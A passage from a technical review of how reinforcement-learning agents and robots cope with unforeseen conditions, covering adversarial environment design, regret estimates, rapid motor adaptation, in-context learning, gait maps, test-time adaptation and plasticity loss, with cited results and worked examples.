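An adversary rewarded only for the agent's failure does equally well with the last two mazes, and once the agent starts to solve the winding one, it does best by walling in the goal. PAIRED's adversary chooses the wall with one gap. Once the main agent also scores 0.8 there, the winding maze has the higher estimated regret, so training moves on to that harder maze. However, if an expert could score 0.6 in the winding maze, that maze has the largest true regret from the start, and PAIRED underestimates it because the antagonist isn't yet good enough.

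In theory, the main agent has the smallest possible worst-case regret when neither the adversary nor either agent can gain by changing its behaviour, and the adversary and antagonist are also making the best joint choice. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret may not have the best average score. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five environments, where one policy scores 75 in all of them. Five other policies each score 0 in a different environment and 100 in the remaining four. Random training favours one of these five because they average 80, but the largest regret for each is 100, compared with 25 for the steady policy.

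The agents then attempted mazes designed by a person. PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts at one labyrinth and 18% at another maze. Agents whose adversary was trained only to make them fail succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random blocks never succeeded. These figures come from five training runs per method, with ten attempts each. PAIRED's success rates are low, but its adversary was given no information about what a maze looks like.

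Algorithms that select levels can outperform those that design them. Prioritized Level Replay generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates for further practice. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found that it worked even better when the agent learned only from the replayed levels, not from its first attempts at new ones. In the mazes, agents trained with replay for 250 million steps outperformed PAIRED agents trained for 3 billion.

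Jiang and colleagues also found that PAIRED could fail badly. In a car-racing game, its adversary chose tracks that suited the antagonist. The tracks became simpler over time, and the main agent drove poorly even on easy ones. Training on random tracks gave better results, and their version of replay did better still. Agents trained with replay also did well on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which the training generator could not have produced because it drew each track from at most 12 control points. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) extended replay by making small random changes to high-scoring levels, so that new levels could build on earlier ones.

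### What is wrong with the regret estimates

Replay methods have no antagonist, so they have to estimate regret from the agent's own predictions of its future reward. One common estimate, MaxMC, takes the best return the agent has ever achieved on a level and subtracts the return it now expects. Another, positive value loss, averages how much the agent's results exceeded its predictions, ignoring the moments when they fell short.

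Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked both estimates on a simulated robot navigating around obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot almost never solved to those it almost always did. The levels it sometimes solved should have been the most useful for practice. MaxMC instead slightly favoured levels the robot already solved. Positive value loss weakly favoured the sometimes-solved levels but also gave high scores to many that the robot had mastered. As a result, the robot spent much of its practice on levels it could already solve. When several robots had to navigate at once, the regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels.

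Rutherford and colleagues instead chose levels by learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time and zero for one it always or never solves. They tested the resulting agents on 10,000 new solvable levels. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success rates, but when each agent was judged on its own weakest levels, those trained by learnability did better. In an experiment where they could calculate true regret, using only levels they knew to be solvable, choosing levels by true regret worked about as well as choosing them by learnability. This suggests that the problem was the regret estimates rather than the idea of training on high-regret levels.

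*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that learnability also has a flaw, since it gives a difficult but solvable level a score of zero until the agent first solves it. Researchers have not settled on one measure. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, while *TRACED* (2025) proposes a new approximation of regret.

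Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so the agent must first fetch a key. Few random mazes are like this, and replay methods failed as the mazes grew because they depend on finding useful levels by chance. The usual estimates of regret also tend to overlook such mazes. Positive value loss favours levels where the agent does better than predicted, but on hard levels it mostly does worse. MaxMC needs the agent to have done well on a level at least once.

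Mead and colleagues' own estimate measures how far the agent's expected total reward falls below the highest value it reached along the way. Combining this estimate with a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it outperformed existing methods, especially in larger mazes. But if the agent's predictions are too optimistic, an impossible maze can get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. Like learnability, the estimate then overlooks levels that the agent could solve but hasn't yet.

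Choosing training levels by regret can hold back learning even when regret is calculated exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that once the agent can no longer reduce its largest regret, the adversary keeps choosing the levels where that regret occurs. For example, a robot that cannot tell wet floors from dry ones will have a regret of at least 2.6 points on one of them, however long it trains. If it also loses 2 points at narrow doorways because it needs practice, the adversary will keep sending it to those floors and never to a doorway. The paper refines the objective so that learning continues on the other levels.

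### A walking robot in the Alps

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) took ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on a hike up the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland. Its policy had trained only in simulation, so the hike tested it under conditions that nobody had programmed. A teacher policy first learned to walk with exact knowledge of the terrain. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher using sensor readings like those of the real robot, including a map of the ground that could be noisy, biased or incomplete. The student learned how much to rely on the map and when to rely on the leg sensors instead.

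The route was 2.2 km long, with 120 m of climbing and slopes of up to 38%. ANYmal reached the summit in 31 minutes, 4 minutes faster than the time on the hiking sign, and finished the route in 78 minutes, compared with a hiking planner's estimate of 76. It never fell, and it stopped only for the team to fix a detached shoe and change the batteries.

Miki and colleagues also reported no falls in their other outdoor tests, which included snow, forests and underground tunnels. The robot's map was often wrong in these places. Overhanging branches appeared as tall obstacles, soft vegetation looked solid, and a shiny metal floor seemed to contain a trench.

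The results are impressive, but the hike was a single trial on one route. The policy also follows a commanded speed and direction, so the hike tested its walking but not its ability to find a path.

In controlled tests, the robot made ten attempts at each of several wooden steps and reliably climbed those up to 30.5 cm high. When it failed at these heights, it usually sidestepped the obstacle instead of falling. It hesitated in front of steps above 32 cm, which were at or beyond its physical limits. An earlier policy that walked by feel alone had trouble with 20 cm steps.

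### Generated worlds and robots that follow instructions

Generative world models could provide environments that nobody has programmed. These networks learn from recordings to predict what an agent will see after each action, so an agent can practise inside their predictions. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that world models could allow more practice than the original simulator does. A model trained on videos of kitchens, for example, might produce a cluttered worktop without anyone specifying the objects on it. But the variety of its scenes still comes from its recordings, and an agent may learn tricks that work only because the model gets the physics wrong. In the Push-T experiments described earlier, changing the background colour made planning with two of the world models fail almost every time. Such fragile models would be a poor source of training scenes unlike those in their own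 data.

Pretraining is another source of variety. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, build on networks already trained on large collections of images and text. Developers typically train these models to copy demonstrations first, then sometimes use reinforcement learning to improve their success rate.

In *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (September 2026), Ma, Li and colleagues tested how well the second stage transfers, using two such models, π0 and π0.5. In MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the models practised 45 tasks and then attempted five unseen ones. In CALVIN, which has four simulated scenes, A to D, the models had to complete five instructions in a row in scene D, after reinforcement learning either in the other three scenes or in D itself. The table shows success rates in per cent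 and gives the better result where two standard algorithms differed. Uni-TMPO is Ma and colleagues' own method.

| Test | Model | Demonstrations only | Standard reinforcement learning | Uni-TMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen MetaWorld tasks | π0 | 49.9 | 65.5 | 69.9 |
| Unseen MetaWorld tasks | π0.5 | 41.2 | 47.8 | 59.3 |
| CALVIN D, practice in A–C | π0 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 61.9 |
| CALVIN D, practice in A–C | π0.5 | 61.3 | 79.1 | 82.1 |
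| CALVIN D, practice in D | π0 | 57.5 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| CALVIN D, practice in D | π0.5 | 61.3 | 87.0 | 89.2 |

Practice helped on unseen tasks, but less than on familiar ones. On 50 MetaWorld tasks that the models had practised, standard reinforcement learning raised π0 from 50.8% to 85.8%, a gain of 35 points, compared with about 16 on unseen tasks.

Standard reinforcement learning in scenes A to C brought π0 no clear benefit in the new scene, D. Its score there fell by 2.2 points, but with 1,000 test sequences per model, chance alone could easily produce a drop of this size. The same kind of training raised π0.5's score in scene D by about 18 points, so the effect depends heavily on the starting model.

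Ma and colleagues think standard reinforcement learning transfers poorly because it discards alternative strategies. If two routes both reach the goal but one earns slightly more reward, training favors a policy that drops the other. In their simulated test with two routes around a wall, the trained policy took the shorter route in 95% of its successful attempts, and it failed when they blocked that route.

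Uni-TMPO instead compares several attempts from the same starting point and gives each a target share proportional to e^(βR), where R is its standardised reward and β controls how strongly the method favours higher rewards. With β at 1, an attempt whose standardised reward is 0.1 higher gets a share only about 10% larger. The policy then learns to match these shares. In the wall test, it split its successful attempts 55 to 45 between the routes and still reached the goal when the shorter route was blocked. A real robot arm that could place a block on either of two targets showed the same pattern in a handful of runs. The method can only preserve strategies that appear among the sampled attempts, so it does not help if the model has never tried the one it will need.

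### What the designer did not vary

The main objection to varied training is that it covers only what the designer thought to vary. Automatic domain randomisation widens the ranges of its parameters but never adds a parameter. An adversary that places blocks cannot make the floor slippery. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods will not produce robust policies if the parameters they vary are a poor match for the conditions of use. Training on more levels doesn't solve the problem either, since CoinRun's generator never moved the coin, however many levels it built.

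The usual reply is that enough variety teaches general strategies. Akkaya and colleagues argue that when a network cannot memorise a separate solution for every environment, it has to learn how to adjust to whichever one it is in. Two results give this some support. In the maze experiments, the agent trained by the improved version of replay learned roughly to follow the right-hand wall, which works in mazes of any size as long as the walls are all connected. ANYmal could cope with snow, branches and reflections because it had learned to handle errors in its map, whatever their cause. Its designers had to anticipate that the map could be wrong, but they did not have to anticipate every possible error.

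The reply is most convincing when an unforeseen change acts through properties that varied in training. A rubber glove, for instance, alters the friction and shape of the fingers, and the simulator had varied both friction and geometry. But if a feature never changes in training, training does not discourage the agent from relying on it. Varying everything else may make the agent rely on it more, because the constant feature becomes the most reliable cue.

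Designers can partly prepare a policy for changes they cannot list in advance. Akkaya and colleagues used random networks to disturb the simulation, to stand in for physical effects it left out. The test with strapped fingers may be their best evidence that such training prepares a policy for changes beyond the listed parameters, since straps limit how the fingers can move as well as how they grip. But without a count of successes and failures, we cannot tell how much the straps impaired the hand. Another limitation is that the same team chose both the test disturbances and the training.

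## Experiments with agents that adapt after deployment

A policy that cannot tell two conditions apart must treat them alike, so researchers have built agents that work out during use which conditions they are in. After deployment, some of these agents update an estimate of the current conditions, while others change the contents of their memory, their choice among stored behaviours, or the weights of their neural network (the numbers that training adjusts). Agents with explicit rules about the world can also repair those rules, as some did in the blind tests discussed later.

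### Estimating the conditions

When a walking robot commands a joint to move, the actual movement differs from the command in a way that depends on the load, the friction and other conditions. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), used this difference to help a four-legged robot adjust within a second.

Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the simulator supplies the true conditions as 17 numbers, which cover the load and its position, the strength of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground underfoot. One network compresses these into eight numbers. The base policy uses those eight numbers, the robot's current state and its last action to choose joint positions. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so the first learns to keep the information that matters for walking.

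A real robot has no access to the true conditions, so in the second phase another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. The simulator can calculate the correct values, so the module learns from labelled examples. The simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are useless at first, so its training data includes bad walking as well as good. After this phase, neither network changes. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the base policy acts a hundred times a second.

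Kumar and colleagues tested the policy on a 12 kg robot without further training. The robot never failed on sand, mud or tall grass. It walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, crossed a pile of cement and a pile of pebbles in 80%, and crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic on its feet in 90%. Training had included no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. In one run on the oily sheet, two of the module's eight outputs shifted when the robot began to slip. They stayed shifted after its gait recovered because the surface was still slippery. With the module switched off, the robot could walk on a wooden floor but couldn't move forward carrying more than 8 kg, compared with up to 12 kg when the module was on.

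The indoor tests had only five trials per task, so the simulated comparison is more precise. The simulation used a slightly wider range of conditions than training did (for example, loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6) and changed them about once every 100 steps.

| Policy | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation | 62.4% |
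| Estimates the physical quantities themselves | 56.5% |
| Base policy without the adaptation module | 52.1% |
| Tunes the eight numbers by trial and error | 41.7% |

The robot did almost as well with the module as it did when given the true conditions. Estimating the physical quantities directly worked much worse, probably because different combinations can have the same effect on the robot's movements. For example, a heavier load and weaker motors might affect walking in the same way, and the robot doesn't need to tell them apart if both require the same step. But a delivery rover choosing between repairs and another route does need to know the cause, so a description learned for walking may be of little use for planning. The method in the last row normally needs four to eight minutes of data from each new setting, so it could not adapt in time.

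The module always produces eight numbers, even when the conditions are so unusual that they mean nothing. Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, added a check for this and a cautious gait to fall back on. Their adaptation network receives a random input along with about a third of a second of recent history. Training pushes it towards the right description whatever the random input, so its answers agree on familiar histories. On unfamiliar ones they tend to differ. The robot compares the answers for eight random inputs, calculates their variance v, and uses the description

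α × (average answer) + (1 − α) × (fallback), where α = exp(−β × max(v − δ, 0)).

The fallback is a description of all zeros. The designers choose δ so that α equals 1 for 90% of histories from the training conditions, and β so that α drops to 0.01 at the 99th percentile of variance. Halfway between those two levels of variance, α is 0.1, so the robot shifts to the fallback quite abruptly.

To give the fallback a suitable gait, the designers supplied the all-zero description during part of the training, while an adversary learned to push the robot in the most damaging direction. The robot trained only on flat, solid ground, at weights from 1 kg below normal to 3 kg above. The table shows average simulation scores, with a maximum of 1, and successes on a real robot that had to carry 9 kg, cross a slippery surface or walk from a ramp onto foam. Moderate changes included a 6 kg load or a 5° slope,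 and large ones a 9 kg load or a 10° slope.

| Method | Training conditions | Moderate change | Large change | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 15 of 15 |
| Adversarial training only | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 12 of 15 |
| Adaptation only | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 2 of 15 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 | – |
| GRAM without the uncertainty check | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 | – |
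| Two separate policies with a switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 | – |

GRAM is at or near the top of every column, but the uncertainty check contributes only a little to that result. The same network scored almost as well without it, and switching between separately trained policies gave no benefit after a large change. Most of the gain seems to come from training one network on both ordinary walking and adversarial pushes. In the real-robot trials, GRAM clearly did better than adaptation alone. The trials don't establish that it is more reliable than adversarial training. All three failures between those two methods occurred with adversarial training, but this would happen about one time in nine if they were equally reliable.

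The adversary also limits the fallback, because it could push the robot but not, for example, jam a joint. When Queeney and colleagues widened the training range to include 9 kg loads, adaptation alone did best with such a load. A fallback is therefore most useful for changes that the designer has not thought to include in training.

### Learning within memory

Every step a robot takes provides some evidence about friction, but an agent discovers other facts, such as which two objects combine to make a third, only if it looks for them. Meta-reinforcement learning can train an agent to look for such facts. The agent attempts one task several times in a row and keeps its memory between attempts, which the program clears only when the task changes. Using one attempt to find out how things work can then improve later attempts, just as the floor test helps a robot with ten trips ahead.

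The memory can be a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary, or a transformer, which can access stored records of earlier moments. The weights stay fixed after training, so what the agent learns about a new task exists only in its memory.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes the largest demonstration, in which DeepMind trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) in a simulated 3D world. Each task has its own rules, some of them hidden. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube appear. AdA trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, with one to six attempts per task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. A version of the replay method described earlier gave priority to tasks that AdA could still learn from.

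The team then tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks, with up to 13 attempts at each. Its score improved with more attempts on over 80% of the tasks. In a task where combining the wrong pair of objects makes them disappear, AdA tried different combinations until it found the right one, then repeated the solution more efficiently. After eight attempts it did nearly as well as a copy whose weights had been trained further on the test tasks. On 30 tasks written by hand, AdA improved about as fast as human players. The players reported lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores.

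A plain recurrent network failed to adapt in this world, while a larger transformer, a longer memory and a larger pool of tasks all helped. The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so AdA's high scores on them show that it can work out new combinations of familiar rules. AdA could not solve a task in which it had to use one object as a tool to move another, although people could. Such situations were extremely rare in training, which suggests that AdA's ability to adapt may not extend far beyond what it commonly met there.

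*In-context reinforcement learning* is a newer name for adaptation without changes to the weights. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that early agents of this type did well only on tasks similar to those in training. One hypothesis is that such an agent identifies the training task most like the new one and acts as if it were doing that task. If so, it isn't really learning, and will fail when no training task is close enough.

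There is some evidence that later agents generalise better. In work that the survey describes, Laskin and colleagues trained a network to imitate another algorithm's entire learning history, from its early mistakes to its later successes. They tested the network on problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and arranged the payoffs so that the best choices from training would do badly. The network still had almost as little regret as standard algorithms for such problems. Moeini and colleagues consider it an open question why this better generalisation occurs.

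A test on unseen tasks can therefore use new values from within the training range or conditions outside it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) included both. In two tasks, a simulated animal had to run at a target speed. Training drew speeds from 0.5 to 2 times a base value, and the test used other speeds from the same range, so it tested interpolation. In three navigation tasks, the goals and obstacles were near the centre during training and near the edges in the test, and the agent couldn't sense where they were from a distance. This test changed the layout but still used familiar elements.

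The agents had to earn reward while keeping a separate total, called the cost, within a budget. Hitting an obstacle, for example, adds to the cost. Kwon and colleagues added a shield to an existing agent, SCARED. The shield predicts the future cost of each possible action and makes the agent less likely to choose actions that would exceed the remaining budget. In the tasks with continuous movements, an action predicted to exceed the budget by 2 units gets about 14% of the weight of one predicted to stay within it.

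In the simplest navigation task, the shield raised the average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and cut the cost from 1.66 to 0.87. It also cut the cost in both running tasks, but the return rose from 248 to 324 in one and fell from 253 to 154 in the other. That fall was the worst result for reward, and it came in a test of interpolation. Kwon and colleagues attribute it to errors in the shield's predictions, which were largest in that task. The two kinds of test use different tasks, so their scores cannot be used to measure how much the change in layout itself reduced performance.

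### Choosing among stored behaviours

An agent can also prepare many ways of doing a job and find out later which still work. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used this approach with a six-legged robot that had to keep walking after damage. The robot did not need to diagnose the damage or have a plan for it.

Before deployment, a program builds a map of different gaits for the undamaged robot in simulation. It sorts gaits by the share of time that each of the six legs touches the ground, with five possible values per leg, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. For each combination, it searches for the fastest gait. The finished map contains about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed.

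When the robot's performance drops, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it and measures the speed. It then corrects the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones, so one bad result can lead the robot to avoid a whole group of gaits that rely on a broken leg. It chooses the next gait based on both predicted speed and uncertainty. The search ends when a tested gait reaches 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

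Suppose the first gait is predicted to reach 0.30 metres per second but reaches only 0.05. The robot lowers its predictions for similar gaits and tries a different one, which reaches 0.20. If the best remaining prediction is now 0.22, the search stops, because 0.20 is more than 90% of 0.22.

The table shows the median speeds after the search, in metres per second, along with those of a standard hand-designed gait.

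| Condition | Standard gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials, and between 24 and 134 seconds in 90% of runs. The standard gait is a weak comparison because it was never meant for a damaged robot, but the damaged robot also regained between half and three quarters of its undamaged speed. Recovery depended on the map, since a similar search without it, over the 36 numbers that define a gait, found no gait that worked. A robot arm with eight joints recovered from 14 kinds of damage in less than two minutes, usually with fewer than ten trials.

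The method relies on some stored behaviour still working. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) points out that this is true mainly of complex robots, such as those with many legs. A two-wheeled robot that loses a wheel has no good alternative.

### Changing the weights

If nothing the agent already knows is good enough, it may have to change its network. Ordinary training looks for weights that work well immediately. Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, looks for weights that work well after a small amount of further training. For weights θ and a task with loss L (a measure of error), one step of further training gives

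θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the slope of the loss and η sets the size of the step. MAML chooses θ to minimise the average of L(θ′) over many training tasks.

Suppose a controller has one setting, x, and its loss is x² on dry floors and 4(x − 10)² on wet ones. Both floors are equally common, and the step size η is 0.1. Ordinary training gives x = 8, which minimizes the average loss before any adjustment. MAML gives x = 2, which minimizes the average loss after one gradient step on the actual floor. Before that step, the average loss is 130 for MAML and 40 for ordinary training. Afterward, it is 6.4 for MAML and 20.8 for ordinary training. MAML can start close to the best value for dry floors because the loss on wet floors is steep, so a single step corrects most of the error there.

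In reinforcement learning, the agent has to estimate the gradient from its own attempts, so it needs rewards in the new conditions. Kumar and colleagues note that methods like this have worked on real robots but require several attempts in each new setting. Kwon and colleagues tested two methods that changed the agent's weights during the test, including a version of MAML with a penalty for costs. These methods either failed to reduce costs consistently or lost a lot of reward.

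Rewards are often unavailable after deployment because nobody is there to measure them. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) uses the robot's own actions as the training signal instead. One part of the network turns images into features, and another chooses actions from those features. A third part uses the features from before and after each movement to predict which action the robot took. Because that action is already known, the network can keep training on this prediction. During deployment, it makes one small update per time step to the feature and prediction parts and leaves the part that chooses actions unchanged.

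The tests changed what the agent saw, with new colours, moving video backgrounds, distracting objects and, for a real robot arm, disco lights. Adaptation improved results in 31 of 36 environments. For a simulated walker in new colours, it raised the average return from 406 to 468. In episodes ten times as long, the gain was larger, from 3,830 to 5,505. Adaptation also did better than domain randomisation on six of nine tasks with new colours, though the walker was an exception. These results provide little evidence about other kinds of change. For example, if a slip would do more damage because the robot is carrying glass, the robot's action predictions stay as accurate as before, so they provide no signal that it should slow down.

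Hansen and colleagues' method trains on correct labels, even without rewards. Other methods train on the model's own predictions. For instance, an image classifier can adapt to blurred pictures by making its predictions more confident. If it gives a 60% probability that a blurred dog is a cat, this training pushes that probability higher.

Over time, such mistakes can build on each other until the model gives nearly every picture one of a few labels. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) call this failure model collapse in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. *RDumb* (2023) found that simply returning the model to its original weights at regular intervals worked better than a more elaborate method. But each reset discards what the model has learned, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a sharp drop in accuracy after every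 one. The same paper shows that long-run adaptation is also a problem under shifts other than damaged images.

Lim and colleagues therefore reset the model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few labels, and they reset only the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to begin. This improved on the previous best result by 44% on their hardest benchmark. However, this rule could trigger an unnecessary reset when a robot enters a corridor containing only doors, because a model that is working correctly will also predict "door" every time.

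Language models can have the same problem. In one form of test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers a question many times and the program rewards whichever answer is most common. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses questions with two possible answers, where more tries make the majority more likely to be right only if each try is right more than half the time. If each try is right 40% of the time, a vote of nine tries picks the right answer in 27% of cases and a vote of 99 tries in only about 2%. Training then makes the wrong answer even more common. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), wrong majorities are much more frequent on harder questions, where the model most needs to improve. That paper's remedy is to check answers with an outside tool and give verified ones more weight.

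### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

A network that keeps learning can lose skills it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a robot that spends a month on wet floors may become slow on dry ones, because the weights that let it move quickly there have changed. Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which the network becomes worse at learning anything new.

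In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things, by training image classifiers on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear model, or worse. The team also used PPO to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk while the friction changed every 2 million steps. The ant did well until the first change, then got worse with each later one.

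PPO eventually failed even when the friction stayed constant. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. An agent's data change as its behaviour changes, even if its environment stays the same. A robot that acted and learned 50 times a second would reach 20 million steps in less than five days.

Most of the ant's network had become inactive by then. Dohare and colleagues addressed this with continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least useful units to random values at each step. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, this kept the ant walking well.

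Liu and Mou (2026) question how serious the problem is outside such tests. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, they replaced sudden changes of task with gradual ones, for example by mixing more and more examples of the new task with the old, and the networks kept their ability to learn for much longer. They argue that a small change moves the best weights only slightly, so ordinary training can follow them. They acknowledge that robots often face sudden changes, and a robot that moves onto an unfamiliar floor cannot make that change gradual.

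*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tested continual backpropagation on simulated robots in changing environments and found that it generally did not improve on the algorithm it was added to. The paper concludes that keeping old skills was a harder problem there than staying able to learn new ones. But in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found that language models do suffer plasticity loss, a decline in the ability to learn. They repeatedly trained models on a cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) per language, and after each cycle measured how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. The two smallest models, with 5 and 12 million parameters, became worse at learning it after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters got worse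 only after the seventh cycle, or 280 billion tokens, and the largest, with 314 million, declined later still.

They also found a decline when the mix of languages stayed constant, which fits the result for the ant with constant friction. Sudden changes therefore seem to worsen the decline but are probably not its only cause. The decline may be partly reversible, since *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again can restore much of a network's early ability to learn new features.

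Agents with fixed weights avoid both problems. When the robot in Kumar and colleagues' experiments leaves an oily patch, its estimate can change back, and the robot still has its gait for firm ground.

### When trying things out is dangerous

An agent can adapt by trial and error only if it can survive the trials. Kumar and colleagues chose not to collect data on the real robot partly because even three to five minutes of walking with a poor policy could damage it. When a method failed drastically in their indoor tests, they stopped after two trials to protect the hardware. Their own method needs no deliberate experiments, but the robot still has to slip before it can detect an oily surface, and at the edge of a drop that would be too late.

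In two of the navigation tasks that Kwon and colleagues studied, the shielded agent started with higher costs than the unshielded agent. Its costs fell below the unshielded agent's only in the second episode of one task and the third of the other, and from then on were 20% to 25% lower on average. This later reduction does not help if the first collision destroys the robot.

Training can also teach an agent to take such risks. AdA learned to explore in a world that reset after every attempt, so a wrong combination of objects wasted at most 40 seconds. Nothing in that training would discourage an agent from exploring the same way where mistakes are permanent. Adaptation itself can also be hazardous, as in the X-15 accident described later.

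### How much experience each method needs

The experiments used different robots and tasks, so the amounts of experience in the table give only a rough comparison.

| Method | Experience in the new conditions | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid motor adaptation | About half a second of movement | The change acts through properties that training varied |
| GRAM | About a third of a second | The same, or else a cautious gait that suits the change |
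| AdA | Up to 13 attempts of 10–40 seconds | Familiar kinds of rule, and a reset after each attempt |
| In-context agent with a shield | A few episodes | Observed rewards and costs, and survivable early mistakes |
| Map of gaits | About eight trials in one minute | A way to measure speed, and a stored gait that still works |
| MAML | Several attempts | Rewards, and tasks similar enough for a small update to help |
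| Self-supervised updates | A small update at every time step | A change in appearance while the task stays the same |
| Continued reinforcement learning | Up to millions of steps | Rewards, many survivable failures and a network that can still learn |

The methods that adapt fastest do most of their learning in simulation, before deployment. Kumar and colleagues trained their base policy for 1.2 billion steps so that half a second on the real robot would be enough to adapt, and AdA needed 100 billion steps before it could learn a task in minutes. An agent that adapts this quickly is mostly learning which of the situations it has prepared for, or which combination of them, it is now in.

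The map of gaits depends less than the other methods on foreseeing the change. Its designers simulated only a healthy robot walking in many different ways, yet the robot still recovered after losing two legs. They did have to foresee that walking speed would remain the right thing to measure.

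## Experiments with counterfactual reasoning as a supplement

An agent that could imagine unfamiliar conditions might be prepared for more of them than an agent that only recognises familiar ones. *Counterfactual learning in enhancing resilience in autonomous agent systems* (Samarasinghe, 2023) proposes using counterfactuals to prepare agents in this way. The agent would look at what has just happened, work out how things would have gone in other circumstances, and adjust its behaviour before those circumstances arise.

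Samarasinghe describes three uses of counterfactual reasoning. An agent can add to its knowledge by working out the results of things it hasn't tried. It can also assess its decisions, as programs do in counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for games with hidden information. The program plays against itself and estimates how much better it would have done with each action it didn't take. Finally, counterfactuals can explain causes and effects to the people who build agents. For example, one system shows people teaching a robot how other constraints would change its movements.

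The paper reports no experiment. Its examples show that counterfactuals are useful, but usually where the possibilities are known beforehand, as in a game with fixed rules. Samarasinghe also concedes that the method can be unstable, since a small change in the situation can lead to a very different recommendation. Because the recommended actions may go beyond anything the designers modelled, the agent may need further checks before it acts.

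Researchers often use "counterfactual" loosely to mean any untried action or altered environment, not only a past case replayed with the same chance events.

### One slip, replayed

Suppose 20% of floors are wet and the robot can't tell which. It takes the fast route, slips and loses 20 points. Would it have done better to test the floor first, which loses 1 point, and then choose a route?

The robot starts by inferring the chance events behind the slip. It slips on a wet floor in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of all trips and on a dry floor in 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%, so this floor was wet with a probability of two thirds. Next, it replaces its action with the test. Then it replays the trip with the same chance events. If the floor was wet, it would have taken the slow route and earned 3 points after paying for the test. If the floor was dry, it would have gone fast and slipped again, for a total of −21. The average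 is

(2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × (−21) = −5,

so testing would have saved 15 points on average.

The 15-point gain from testing applies only to the 12% of trips on which the robot falls. On the other 88%, by the same calculation, testing would have lowered the score by 1.82 points on average. The expected gain from testing on the next trip is therefore 0.12 × 15 − 0.88 × 1.82 = 0.2 points, which matches the earlier comparison of 6.6 points with the test and 6.4 without.

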